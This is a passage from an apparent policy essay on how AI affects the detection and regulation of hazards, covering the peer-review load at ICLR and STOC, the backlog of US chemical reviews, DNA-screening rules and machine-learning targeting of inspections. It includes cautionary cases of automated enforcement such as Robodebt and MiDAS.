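This takes up more of reviewers' time, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one manuscript in five is careful work, and that 80% of the careful manuscripts and 20% of the careless ones are well written. An editor who receives 100 manuscripts and passes on only the well-written ones gives reviewers 32 to read, of which 16 are careful. Now suppose that, because of AI, 95% of both kinds are well written and the editor receives 150 manuscripts. Reviewers get about 142, of which about 28 are careful. More careful work reaches them, but they have over four times as much to read, and only one paper in five is careful, down from one in two.

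Real conferences face increases on this scale. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. For 2027 it has 60,000 submissions, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from another conference, STOC. If the number of reviewers and the number of reviews per paper stayed the same, each reviewer would have to write about 13 reviews.

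Many reviewers already delegate some of their work to AI. Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, classed 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated. When it ran its detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, it classed none as fully AI-generated, so the figure is probably about right. But the detector analyzes only the wording, and some of these reviewers may have read the paper and asked a model to write up their notes. The greater danger is that authors and reviewers rely on the same models and miss the same errors.

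References have also become a less reliable sign of care. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) checked all 636 citations in 84 short papers that two models wrote for the study. The older model had invented 55% of its citations and the newer one 18%. In January 2026 GPTZero, another seller of detection software, reported about 100 invented citations in about 50 of the 4,841 papers it had scanned from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. That is only about 1% of the papers. A false reference doesn't make a result wrong, but it does show that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked it up.

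### How one conference adapted

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its organisers explain that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, and that authors who do so may be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. For the 2027 meeting they adopted several rules as an experiment:

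- Each author may submit at most five papers.
- Authors' names and all submitted papers are public.
- An author must appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose substantial use.

Each rule makes up for something that polished text no longer provides. Making names public puts reputations at stake, and making papers public lets reviewers give a manuscript to a language model without breaching confidentiality. The video comes closest to replacing the signal that polished text used to give, because explaining a proof still takes effort if the speaker does not understand it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

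In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow supports several of the rules but worries that the cap could hurt students whose adviser submits many papers, and that videos could count against people who are not native English speakers. AI writing tools seem to have helped non-native speakers most. Kusumegi and colleagues expected that editors who could no longer trust the prose would fall back on authors' reputations, and STOC makes that easier by ending anonymity.

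Despite the cap, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the organisers thought reasonable to expect. There might have been more without the rules. ICLR has limited authors to 20 papers each, and newcomers to one.

STOC's organisers acted within four years of ChatGPT's release, much sooner than institutions were repaired after the arrival of railways, radio or leaded petrol. But theoretical computer science is an easy case, because a proof contains everything needed to check it and software can now do some of the checking. A paper on a toxic chemical is harder to check because its findings depend on whether someone took the samples properly. A researcher who had invented the data could still give a fluent talk about it.

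### Whether discovery outruns the loss of filtering

Faster research helps only if someone can check the results. Suppose experts can check *K* claims about hazards each year, more than *K* claims are waiting, and a share *q* of the claims they check is true. The experts then confirm *qK* hazards a year, however many new claims arrive. If AI lowers *q* from one half to one fifth, *K* has to grow to two and a half times its size for the experts to confirm as many hazards as before. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* repeats a comparison between speeding up research in this situation and widening a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the queue.

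AI can also increase *K*. Before its 2026 meeting, STOC offered authors a private AI review of their papers. Such a review can catch mistakes before a human reviewer spends time on them. AI can also rerun a statistical analysis or search thousands of earlier studies for a conflicting result, and expert panels could use it to keep up with a growing literature. Replication is harder to speed up when it needs new measurements. When Rigby and colleagues traced the illegal CFC-11, for example, they lacked readings that a better language model would not have supplied.

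AI therefore probably speeds up the discovery of hazards that show up in existing data and are easy for others to check. For hazards that need new fieldwork or long experiments, the extra papers could easily take up more time than AI saves. The large studies count papers, citations and topics rather than measuring whether hazards are found sooner, so this is a judgement based on how the stages of research fit together.

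Two kinds of evidence would help settle the question. Journals could plant errors in test manuscripts and randomly assign the manuscripts to reviewers with and without AI. Researchers could also measure the time between the first recorded sign of a hazard and its acceptance by experts, before and after scientists started using language models. A shorter delay with no increase in false alarms would mean that AI's benefits to discovery outweighed its harms. Rerunning old cases such as CFC-11 would be less informative, since current models' training data already includes the outcomes. Drug safety would be a good place to start, because regulators keep dated reports of side effects and public records of their warnings.

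## The pacing problem in biotechnology and chemistry

Once scientists agree that something is hazardous, a government has to decide what to do about it, and it often decides more slowly than the technology changes. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) attributes it both to legislators writing laws as if science and technology would stand still and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower at changing the rules.

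The US Clean Air Act is an example of the first cause. In 1990 Congress tied its requirements for areas with too much ground-level ozone to the limit then in force, even though the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review that limit every five years. When EPA changed the limit in 1997, the requirements stopped making sense, and extensive litigation followed. An older law, the Delaney Clause of 1958, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Carcinogens seemed rare at the time, but later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals can cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Courts held that only Congress could relax the ban, and Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996.

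The British scholar David Collingridge described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it cheaply but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Passing laws faster would not remove this dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of Collingridge's work, which includes several remedies. One was to keep technical options open, for instance by building many small plants instead of a few very large ones.

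*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience with pollution, nuclear power and aviation, and finds it real but less disabling than it sounds. Regulators often lagged and then caught up, partly because a new technology can do harm in familiar ways. Chemists already know how to measure a new engine's exhaust and what the exhaust does to lungs, even though the engine itself may be hard to understand. Control was harder when the harm worked through a newly discovered mechanism, as with CFCs, or when the technology was widespread and loosely defined.

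Late regulation also works only if the source of harm can still be removed. Owners can eventually scrap a polluting car, but an engineered organism that has spread may be impossible to recall.

### Oversight as a queue

Small yearly shortfalls in reviews can add up to a long delay. Suppose a regulator receives 750 substances a year and clears 500. The backlog grows by 250 a year and reaches 1,000 after four years, which is two years of work. A company that submits a substance at that point waits about two years for its turn, even if each review takes no more effort than before.

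AI can speed up the reading and drafting, but it can't shorten a feeding study in which animals have to eat a substance for 90 days. If physical tests take up a share *t* of the review time and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole review becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*t* + (1 − *t*)/*s*)

If tests take up 40% of a review's time and software makes everything else ten times faster, the review takes a little under half as long. Even if everything else took no time, the review would be only 2.5 times faster than before, because the tests would still take the same time.

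That limit applies to the time one substance takes. The number of substances cleared each year could rise by more if outside laboratories do the tests and the regulator's staff work on other files while they wait for the results. But submissions may rise too. If the regulator in the example cleared 1,250 substances a year, it would work off its backlog in two years. If AI also helped chemists bring twice as many substances to market, the regulator would receive 1,500 each year and fall behind by 250, as before.

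### Why US chemical reviews are late

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company may not make a new chemical for sale in the United States until EPA has ruled on its risks. The normal deadline is 90 days. The Government Accountability Office's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that EPA typically met this deadline less than 10% of the time in reviews completed from 2017 to 2022. The law permits extensions to 180 days, and applicants often agree to wait longer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. But in May 2026 the American Chemistry Council, the manufacturers' association, counted 453 new chemicals under review, of which 307 had been stalled for more than a year (*The TSCA Backlog*, 2026).

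This looks like the queue in the example, but the number of submissions has been falling. The figures below come from EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* and exclude exemption applications, such as those for chemicals made in small amounts.

| Fiscal year | Notices received | Cases completed, including withdrawals | Cleared without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 80 |
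| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 267 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 79 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 20 |
| 2025 | 175 | 148 | 27 |

Companies sent EPA 61% fewer notices for new chemicals in 2025 than in 2017, so a rise in submissions can't explain the backlog. EPA's output fell even more, by 69%. At the start of November 2025, the agency had 446 notices pending, about three years of work at its 2025 rate.

Congress created much of the extra work when it amended the law in 2016. Before then, EPA made a formal finding on about a fifth of new chemicals and let the rest go to market. It now has to make a finding on every new chemical, and it estimates that this increased its workload about fivefold.

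EPA's strictness may also have slowed its reviews. The share of completed cases that it cleared without restrictions fell from two thirds in 2019 to less than one fifth in 2025. In 2021, it announced that it would stop assuming that workers were adequately protected from new chemicals, which gave reviewers more to assess. But strictness alone doesn't necessarily make the agency slow. It completed even more cases in 2017, when it cleared only about one in six without restrictions.

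Companies cause some of the delay, though how much is disputed. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, accuses industry of spreading myths about who is to blame for it. EPA's figures partly support the group, since EPA was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order on 144 of the 446 notices. New information can also force reviewers to redo their work. Of the 258 risk assessments that EPA completed between October 2024 and March 2025, 80 were revisions of earlier ones.

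There are some weak signs of improvement. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) puts the total backlog, including exemptions, at 571 in June 2026, down from 584 in January. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell finds it promising that 18 chemicals submitted in fiscal 2025 received a decision within six months on average, compared with several years for chemicals generally. But those 18 were both submitted and decided within a single year, so the average excludes every case from that year that took longer.

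The delay mainly burdens companies, because an unreviewed chemical stays off the market, but it can also harm the public. Manufacturers told GAO that slow reviews favour existing chemicals, some of which are more dangerous than the new alternatives. AI has already changed which chemicals wait longest, because EPA gives priority to chemicals for data centres submitted on or after 29 September 2025.

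### How much faster laboratories have become

AI has greatly sped up the design of molecules, and lately of very simple genomes. A chemist who once had to screen thousands of candidates may now need to screen only a few dozen. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The same year, the company Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model attached to their intended targets, compared with less than 0.1% for earlier computational methods. The company tested at most 20 designs per target, and for half of the 52 targets, at least one design attached.

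Automated laboratories speed up the next stage, in which people make and test the designs. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported on an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed recipes for making a protein outside living cells, robots tested them, and the model used the results to propose new ones. After about 36,000 reactions, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40%. This kind of work suits automation because each reaction is small and a machine can measure the result within hours.

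Automating experiments is easier than confirming what they have produced. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the compounds was new. They attributed the error mainly to software that had misread the X-ray patterns used to identify the compounds.

Faster design won't necessarily bring many more products to regulators. Between 1950 and 2012, the number of drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, according to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*. That is roughly a hundredfold fall, even though computers and laboratory equipment improved enormously over the same period. Animal studies and clinical trials still take years, and most candidates fail. Submissions to EPA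 haven't surged either. The agency received fewer in fiscal 2025, including exemptions, than in any of the previous eight years.

AI could also make oversight harder by giving untrained people skills that used to take years to learn. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

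The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. So few people in either group finished that a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Models have improved a great deal since then. The Belfer Center judges that equipment, training and the need for physical experiments still limit misuse, but less than they used to.

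### Engineered organisms and synthetic DNA

Engineered organisms can get stuck between agencies. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, compares two cases in *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (January 2026). A papaya engineered to resist a virus went from a field trial application in 1991 to approval by three agencies in 1997. A mosquito engineered to have only non-biting male offspring has been in the US system since 2010 without full approval, as responsibility for it passed from the Department of Agriculture to the Food and Drug Administration and then to the Environmental Protection Agency. Brazil approved its commercial sale after nine years.

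The problem in the mosquito's case was more that officials took years to decide who should regulate it than that science had outpaced the law. The commission therefore proposes a coordinating office in the White House and a single point of entry for applications. Its 30 options also include small trials of new rules, approvals limited in time or place, and AI to help sort applications. It wants lighter review for familiar products and more scrutiny for novel ones, which fits the finding that regulators cope best with familiar kinds of harm. However, the commission's stated aim is to help the United States compete with China, and it says more about the consequences of delay than about those of a wrong approval.

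Synthetic DNA has the opposite problem, since most of it reaches customers without a regulator reviewing the order. Researchers routinely buy DNA made to a sequence they specify. Many suppliers screen orders by checking the sequence for signs of danger and the customer for a legitimate purpose. US rules push federally funded researchers towards suppliers that screen, but the Belfer Center notes that the rules do not bind the whole private market. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the screening framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Developers have had to update screening tools to recognise AI-designed sequences.

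Voluntary screening puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, because they pay for the checks and may lose impatient customers to suppliers that skip them. A binding rule would remove most of that disadvantage. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require screening. The European Commission had proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. Even if both pass, customers could still order from suppliers elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol addressed a similar problem by restricting trade with countries that did not join.

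The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no provisions on AI, but it bans biological weapons however the agent was made, so it already covers those designed with AI. Its drafters avoided the Clean Air Act's mistake of specifying technical details and instead described the purpose they wanted to forbid. The treaty's greater weakness is that it has no system for verifying compliance.

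### When waiting makes sense

Critics dispute the pacing problem's implication that closing the gap is always good. Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) objects to the view of technology as an outside force that acts on society. People decide what to build and how strictly to check it. Congress, for example, greatly increased EPA's workload by requiring a finding on every new chemical. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, compares a regulator to a firm that can learn more by waiting to invest. A regulator that waits can likewise avoid a bad rule, and in the meantime can often use existing laws on consumer protection or dangerous products.

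A little arithmetic shows when this argument works. Suppose that a rule would cost *C* now and would prevent all the harm from a hazard that is real with probability *p*. If the regulator waits, it will learn whether the hazard is real. If it is, the public suffers harm *L* in the meantime, and the rule then costs *C′*. On average, waiting is cheaper when

*p*(*L* + *C′*) < *C*

Suppose a rule costs $100 million today, the hazard has an even chance of being real, and, if it is real, waiting to find out causes $20 million of harm. If the rule would still cost $100 million later, waiting costs $60 million on average and is the better choice. If the rule would cost $200 million later because companies had built factories around the technology, waiting costs $110 million on average, and the regulator should act at once. Collingridge's dilemma is the case in which *C′* rises quickly while nobody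 yet knows *p*.

Waiting to regulate is easiest to defend for products such as a crop with a familiar trait, where any harm would probably be small and easy to notice. It is harder to defend for DNA screening, because many suppliers already screen, so a rule would add only modest costs, and a single failure could do enormous harm even if the chance of one is very small. Waiting is also useful only if someone uses the time to learn, for example if the regulator tests the product or tracks its use.

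Approvals limited in time or place apply Rinehart's argument, since they let the regulator learn from a small release before allowing a large one. Regular reviews have a similar purpose but can encourage companies to stall. In 1990, California ordered carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles and scheduled a review every two years. The reviews let officials adjust to what was technically possible, but they also led to repeated delays and gave companies an incentive to argue each time that the targets were out of reach.

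Another remedy is to give laws an expiry date. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021) recommends this for financial laws passed after a crisis, when legislators know little about what went wrong. But legislators may simply renew the law. EPA's authority to charge companies for chemical reviews was due to lapse at the end of September 2026. The American Chemistry Council wanted structural changes to the program before then, while EDF accused industry of inventing a deadline for renewing the whole law. Congress extended the authority in a stopgap spending act (Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

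Marchant has since argued for "soft law", meaning codes, standards and other commitments that no court enforces. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, he calls it far from perfect but possibly better than the alternatives. Soft law is quick to write and revise, but it works less well where one careless company can cause the harm the others are trying to prevent, as with voluntary DNA screening.

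AI-assisted review would address the queue more directly. EPA has planned an assistant to find data on similar chemicals, which might save hundreds of staff hours per review, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *EPA to Use AI to Expedite Chemical Reviews*. Borst (2025) reported in *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* that the models did not yet exist in August 2025.

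EPA's figures allow a rough estimate of how much such a tool could speed up reviews. About 32% of EPA's notices were waiting for the company that submitted them. When a queue is fairly steady, the share of cases at a stage roughly equals the share of time a case spends there, so waiting for companies takes up about a third of the review time. If AI did all of EPA's own work instantly and companies took as long as they do now, reviews would be about three times faster. A review that now takes several years would still take far more than 90 days.

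A regulator can also become faster by checking less. In June 2026 a watchdog warned that EPA's new approach to overdue reviews of existing chemicals was a safety shortcut (Borst 2026, *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews*). Review times alone don't show whether AI has made an agency more capable or only more lenient. EPA could test this by giving the same chemicals to reviewers with and without AI and counting the hazards each group misses.

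## Machine learning in inspection and supervision

Regulators can visit very few of the firms whose compliance they have to check. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024). Under the Clean Water Act, EPA and the states are responsible for more than 300,000 facilities and can inspect fewer than 10% of them in a given year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring*. The choice of sites therefore matters a lot, and some regulators now use machine learning to help make it.

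### Ranking the sites

The regulator starts with its own records of what each site does, when inspectors last came and what they found. A program searches these records for patterns associated with violations. One common method builds many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the site broke a rule in the past five years or shipped more than five tons of waste. The trees' combined answers give each site a risk score. Inspectors visit the sites with the highest scores, and their findings go into the records used to train the next version of the model.

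Suppose a regulator oversees 10,000 sites, of which 500 are breaking the rules, and has staff for 500 inspections. If it picks sites at random, about 25 inspections (5%) will find a violator. If it uses a model to pick them, and 30% of the model's picks are violators, the same staff will find 150, six times as many, though they will still miss the other 350. Real regulators seldom choose at random, so the model's gain over the choices of experienced staff is usually smaller.

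Someone also has to decide what the model should predict. Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship that built a model for EPA's hazardous-waste inspections, learned that 30% of inspections found a violation but only about 26% of those violations led to formal enforcement. A model designed to maximise the number of violations found could send inspectors after many minor ones.

Even a model that predicts serious harm may pick the wrong sites to inspect. Suppose it predicts 20 injuries at a sawmill, where an inspection would prevent only one because the work is dangerous even when everyone follows the rules. It predicts ten at a warehouse, where an inspection would prevent three. Ranking the sites by predicted injuries would put the sawmill first, even though inspecting the warehouse would prevent more injuries.

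### Simulations and field tests

The largest gains come from simulations. *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (Hino, Benami and Brooks, 2018) predicted which facilities would fail a water-pollution inspection and estimated that sending inspectors to the riskiest ones would uncover over seven times as many violations as current practice. The estimate fell to twice as many when the plan also had to give every facility some minimum chance of inspection and allow for differences between state budgets. Nobody visited the sites the model selected, so both estimates assume that its predictions hold for places inspectors had rarely seen.

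EPA's hazardous-waste program provides a better test. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone 2018) describes a model trained on records from 2000 to 2013 that would have found 50% more severe violations in 2014 than EPA's own choices did. EPA's staff were not convinced, according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab, which built the model. The lab then proposed a contest in which the agency and the model would each choose half the facilities to inspect. In early results, inspectors found severe violations at 22% of the sites EPA chose and 40% of those the model chose.

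The researchers' later summary, *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment*, puts the gain in the field at 79%, compared with 46% in their estimate from past data. This is reassuring because the past data covered only about 2% of sites, and the model could have done much worse on the rest. EPA has since adopted the model nationwide, but inspectors may still ignore its scores. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed trial that would give Clean Air Act inspectors access to a similar model in stages to see whether they use it.

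Better targeting also doesn't make up for a shortage of inspections. From 2020 to 2024, EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large producers of hazardous waste and found violations at 4,661 (85%) of those inspected, according to an inspector general's report summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Watchdog*. A ranking can help inspectors reach the worst offenders first, but the other 1,328 sites were not inspected in those five years.

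OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, had chosen some of its inspections by lottery, so Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, could measure the effect of an inspection. On average, it led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. They then used simulations to estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a model predicted inspections would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have been nearly as effective, so the sawmill problem seems to matter less in practice than in theory.

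The 9% estimate of each inspection's benefit is uncertain. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that the preplanned analysis found a fall in injuries of only 4%, or 0.8 per inspection, just short of statistical significance. That figure is conservative because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces not selected in the lottery. The doubling from better targeting has only been simulated, because OSHA never sent inspectors to the sites on the model's list.

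Newer field results are mixed. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two sampling plans used in Hangzhou, China, in October 2024. Officials who saw a model's risk scores found problems in 11 of 100 food batches, and those who didn't found them in 9 of 100. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. FINDER, a system from Google and Harvard, did much better. It used web searches and location data to identify restaurants whose customers later looked up symptoms of illness. Inspectors in Las Vegas and Chicago found 52.3% of the flagged restaurants unsafe, compared with 22.7% of those inspected routinely, as Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026) recount in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*.

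### Finding sites from above

A ranking can only include sites that the regulator knows about. The United States has no complete list of its large livestock farms, and one environmental group spent over three years looking through images of a single state, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholars show how machine learning can help environmental monitoring and enforcement*. Cassandra Handan-Nader and Daniel Ho trained an image-recognition model to find these farms. In North Carolina, it located 589 poultry farms that a manual count had missed, adding 15% to the total. The test used existing images and did not check whether the farms broke any rules.

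Wisconsin bars large farms from spreading liquid manure in February and March, when frozen ground lets it run off into streams. *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2025) describes a field trial there in which researchers ran a model on 40,995 satellite images from those two months of 2023 and sent the state 533 possible cases. State staff dismissed most of them after looking at the images, followed up 123 and confirmed manure in 64, of which 11 were illegal.

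Complaints from the public reveal one or two such violations in a typical year, so 11 was a large increase. But the state's staff doubted that the result was worth the effort. Most of the other cases involved farms with fewer than 1,000 "animal units", which the ban doesn't cover, or manure that farmers said they had spread before 1 February. An advocacy group that tried the same model was more enthusiastic, because it also wanted evidence of harmful but legal spreading. The main obstacle to protecting the streams here was the way the rule was written, which better detection could not fix.

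### Banks and medicines

Financial regulators call their monitoring software supervisory technology, or suptech. They use it for tasks such as collecting banks' reports, sorting consumer complaints and looking for suspicious payments. Wellington and Resch report in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers* that 197 financial authorities had at least one such tool in 2025, up from 54 in 2022.

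This overstates the growth because the survey behind the figures also expanded. It covered 134 agencies in 2022, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CCAF Publishes State of Suptech Report, Regulators Step Up Utilization of Technology* (2023). Later editions combined answers from several years. Cambridge SupTech Lab's *The SupTech Pulse bi-weekly newsletter* gives 171 users for 2024, although only 139 authorities took part that year. The 2025 edition draws on 312 authorities over four years (Lehtmets, 2025, *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*). Dividing the number of users by the number of authorities in each edition's data gives a rough share.

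| Edition | Authorities using suptech | Authorities in the data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 54 | 134 | 40% |
| 2024 | 171 | 228 | 75% |
| 2025 | 197 | 312 | 63% |

The number of users nearly quadrupled, but their share rose by only about half. The apparent fall after 2024 probably occurred because new authorities joined the survey, not because agencies gave up their tools.

Supervisors are adopting AI quickly, though not all suptech uses it. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* found in 2026 that about 74% of 35 institutions used AI for supervision, compared with 24% a year earlier. The samples are small, and the most common use was summarising documents. IOSCO (2026), the international organisation of securities regulators, surveyed 49 jurisdictions and found authorities trying to build suptech into their core work. Poorer countries are further behind.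 *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 27 authorities it surveyed in emerging economies were at an early stage. None of the 17 in Africa used AI for core tasks such as inspecting banks or spotting anomalies. One of the more advanced authorities uses AI to find "mule accounts", which criminals use to move money.

About 80% of authorities in the 2024 survey said suptech had improved their data, their decisions and their ability to detect risks, but they were judging their own tools. Supervision can also fail after problems are detected. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that staff had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and been too slow to make it fix the ones they found.

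The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff a language model called Elsa in June 2025. The agency said staff were using it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and identify high-priority targets for inspection. The following month, CNN reported that some employees had found it citing studies that did not exist. A false reference in a summary does little harm if a reviewer looks it up, but this checking reduces the time the reviewer saves.

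Language models could also help inspectors check events against the rules that apply to each site. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) describes a system that searches the text of permits and cites the condition that a polluting event may have violated. Earlier models could only use data that someone had put into a table, such as a site's industry or its measured emissions.

### Blind spots

Inspection records cover only inspected sites. In Hangzhou, the manual plan included tests of 23 batches from fresh food stores. The AI-guided plan included none, because the model rated these stores as very low risk. If their hygiene then got worse, the city would have no new test results to show it, and the model would keep rating them as safe.

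The usual remedy is to keep some inspections random. In the example with 10,000 sites, the regulator could choose 50 of its 500 visits at random. It would find about 135 violators with the model and two or three through the random visits, roughly 12 fewer than if it used the model for every visit. In return, it would get a fair sample of all sites, though one too small to show much in one year. After ten years it would have 500 random visits, enough to reveal a large group of violators that the model was missing. Random visits can also show whether inspections work, as OSHA's lottery did.

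Another remedy is to add information from outside the inspection records. Bhat and colleagues tested this on restaurants in Santa Clara County, California. A score based only on past inspections flagged none of eight restaurants that the county later closed because of vermin. When the researchers added online reviews, which a language model had checked for signs of danger, the score flagged seven, an average of 117 days before they closed.

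The system was tested on past cases, and false alarms could be a serious problem. It also flagged two of the six or seven restaurants used for comparison. At that rate, a county with 5,000 clean restaurants would get around 1,500 false alarms. Reviews and complaints are also imperfect evidence. *Automated Call for Action* cites a Chinese dataset in which the number of complaints varied with an area's income and internet access, and inspectors could not verify about a quarter of the complaints.

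Inspection records also depend on who did the inspecting. Chicago began using a model to rank restaurants for inspection in 2015, and a later review found that the model's most influential input was which group of inspectors had made the last visit. A restaurant's score could therefore depend on how strict its last inspector was. Sending two inspectors separately to the same sample of sites would show how much their findings differ.

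Firms can also learn what a regulator doesn't watch. Many US air-quality monitors used to run only one day in six, on a published schedule. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the other days. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly until it ended. A firm that worked out how a model scores sites could do something similar, for example by splitting one large plant into several small ones. Regulators can respond by making visits unpredictable and by using measurements the firm doesn't control, like the air samples that exposed illegal CFC-11 production.

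### When errors spread

Software can repeat the same mistake for everyone in a database, whereas a careless inspector harms one firm at a time. The three best-known cases of this involved welfare benefits rather than hazard control, and two of them used simple rules, not machine learning.

In Australia, the Robodebt scheme took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with what they had reported while on benefits. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income, their average was A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden that amount in every fortnight without work. Between 2015 and 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, who had to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing. Such a mismatch is a reason to ask the employer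 for records, and the agency should have had to prove the debt.

Michigan used its MiDAS software to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, with penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated decisions and found no fraud in 93% of them. With an error rate that high, checking 100 cases by hand before accusing anyone would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

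The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal shows why human review may not be enough. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications, but the model produced no explanation of the scores. The law could also make parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Reviewers needed to know what had raised each score and to have the power to overrule it. Smaller penalties would have limited the damage from their mistakes.

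A ranking used to target inspections only sends someone to look, so an error wastes a visit. In Michigan and Australia, by contrast, the software's output led straight to a demand for money. If a regulator starts with rankings and later lets the scores trigger fines, its system becomes like the ones in Michigan and Australia, even if the model stays the same.

Automated enforcement can fail even when it is accurate. Fresno, California, had rules about when households could water their lawns, and its smart meters could detect every violation. In *Man vs. Machine*, a field experiment by Oliver Browne and colleagues, automated enforcement raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14% and cut violations by 17%. It also increased customer complaints by 1,102%. The city suspended the fines, weakened the rules and then essentially outlawed automated enforcement, according to the Cato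 Institute's *Man versus Machine*. People may tolerate a strict rule when few violators are caught, so a regulator that plans to catch everyone may first have to make the rule more reasonable.

### Rare catastrophes

All of these models learn from events that happen often. Explosions, reactor accidents and escapes of dangerous pathogens are rare enough that a regulator may have no examples at all. Suppose that 10,000 chemical plants have run for 15 years without a certain kind of explosion, which makes 150,000 plant-years. If the true rate were one explosion per 50,000 plant-years, the chance of such a clean record would be

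e^(−150,000/50,000) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%

By the usual statistical standard, the record barely rules out a rate of one explosion every five years across all plants. It also gives a model no basis for predicting which plants are most at risk.

A regulator can try to predict problems that are more common than disasters and tend to come before them, such as leaks or skipped repairs. This works if badly run firms are careless about everything, and there is some evidence that they are. Data Science for Social Good found that facilities releasing dioxins into streams were also more likely to break hazardous-waste rules.

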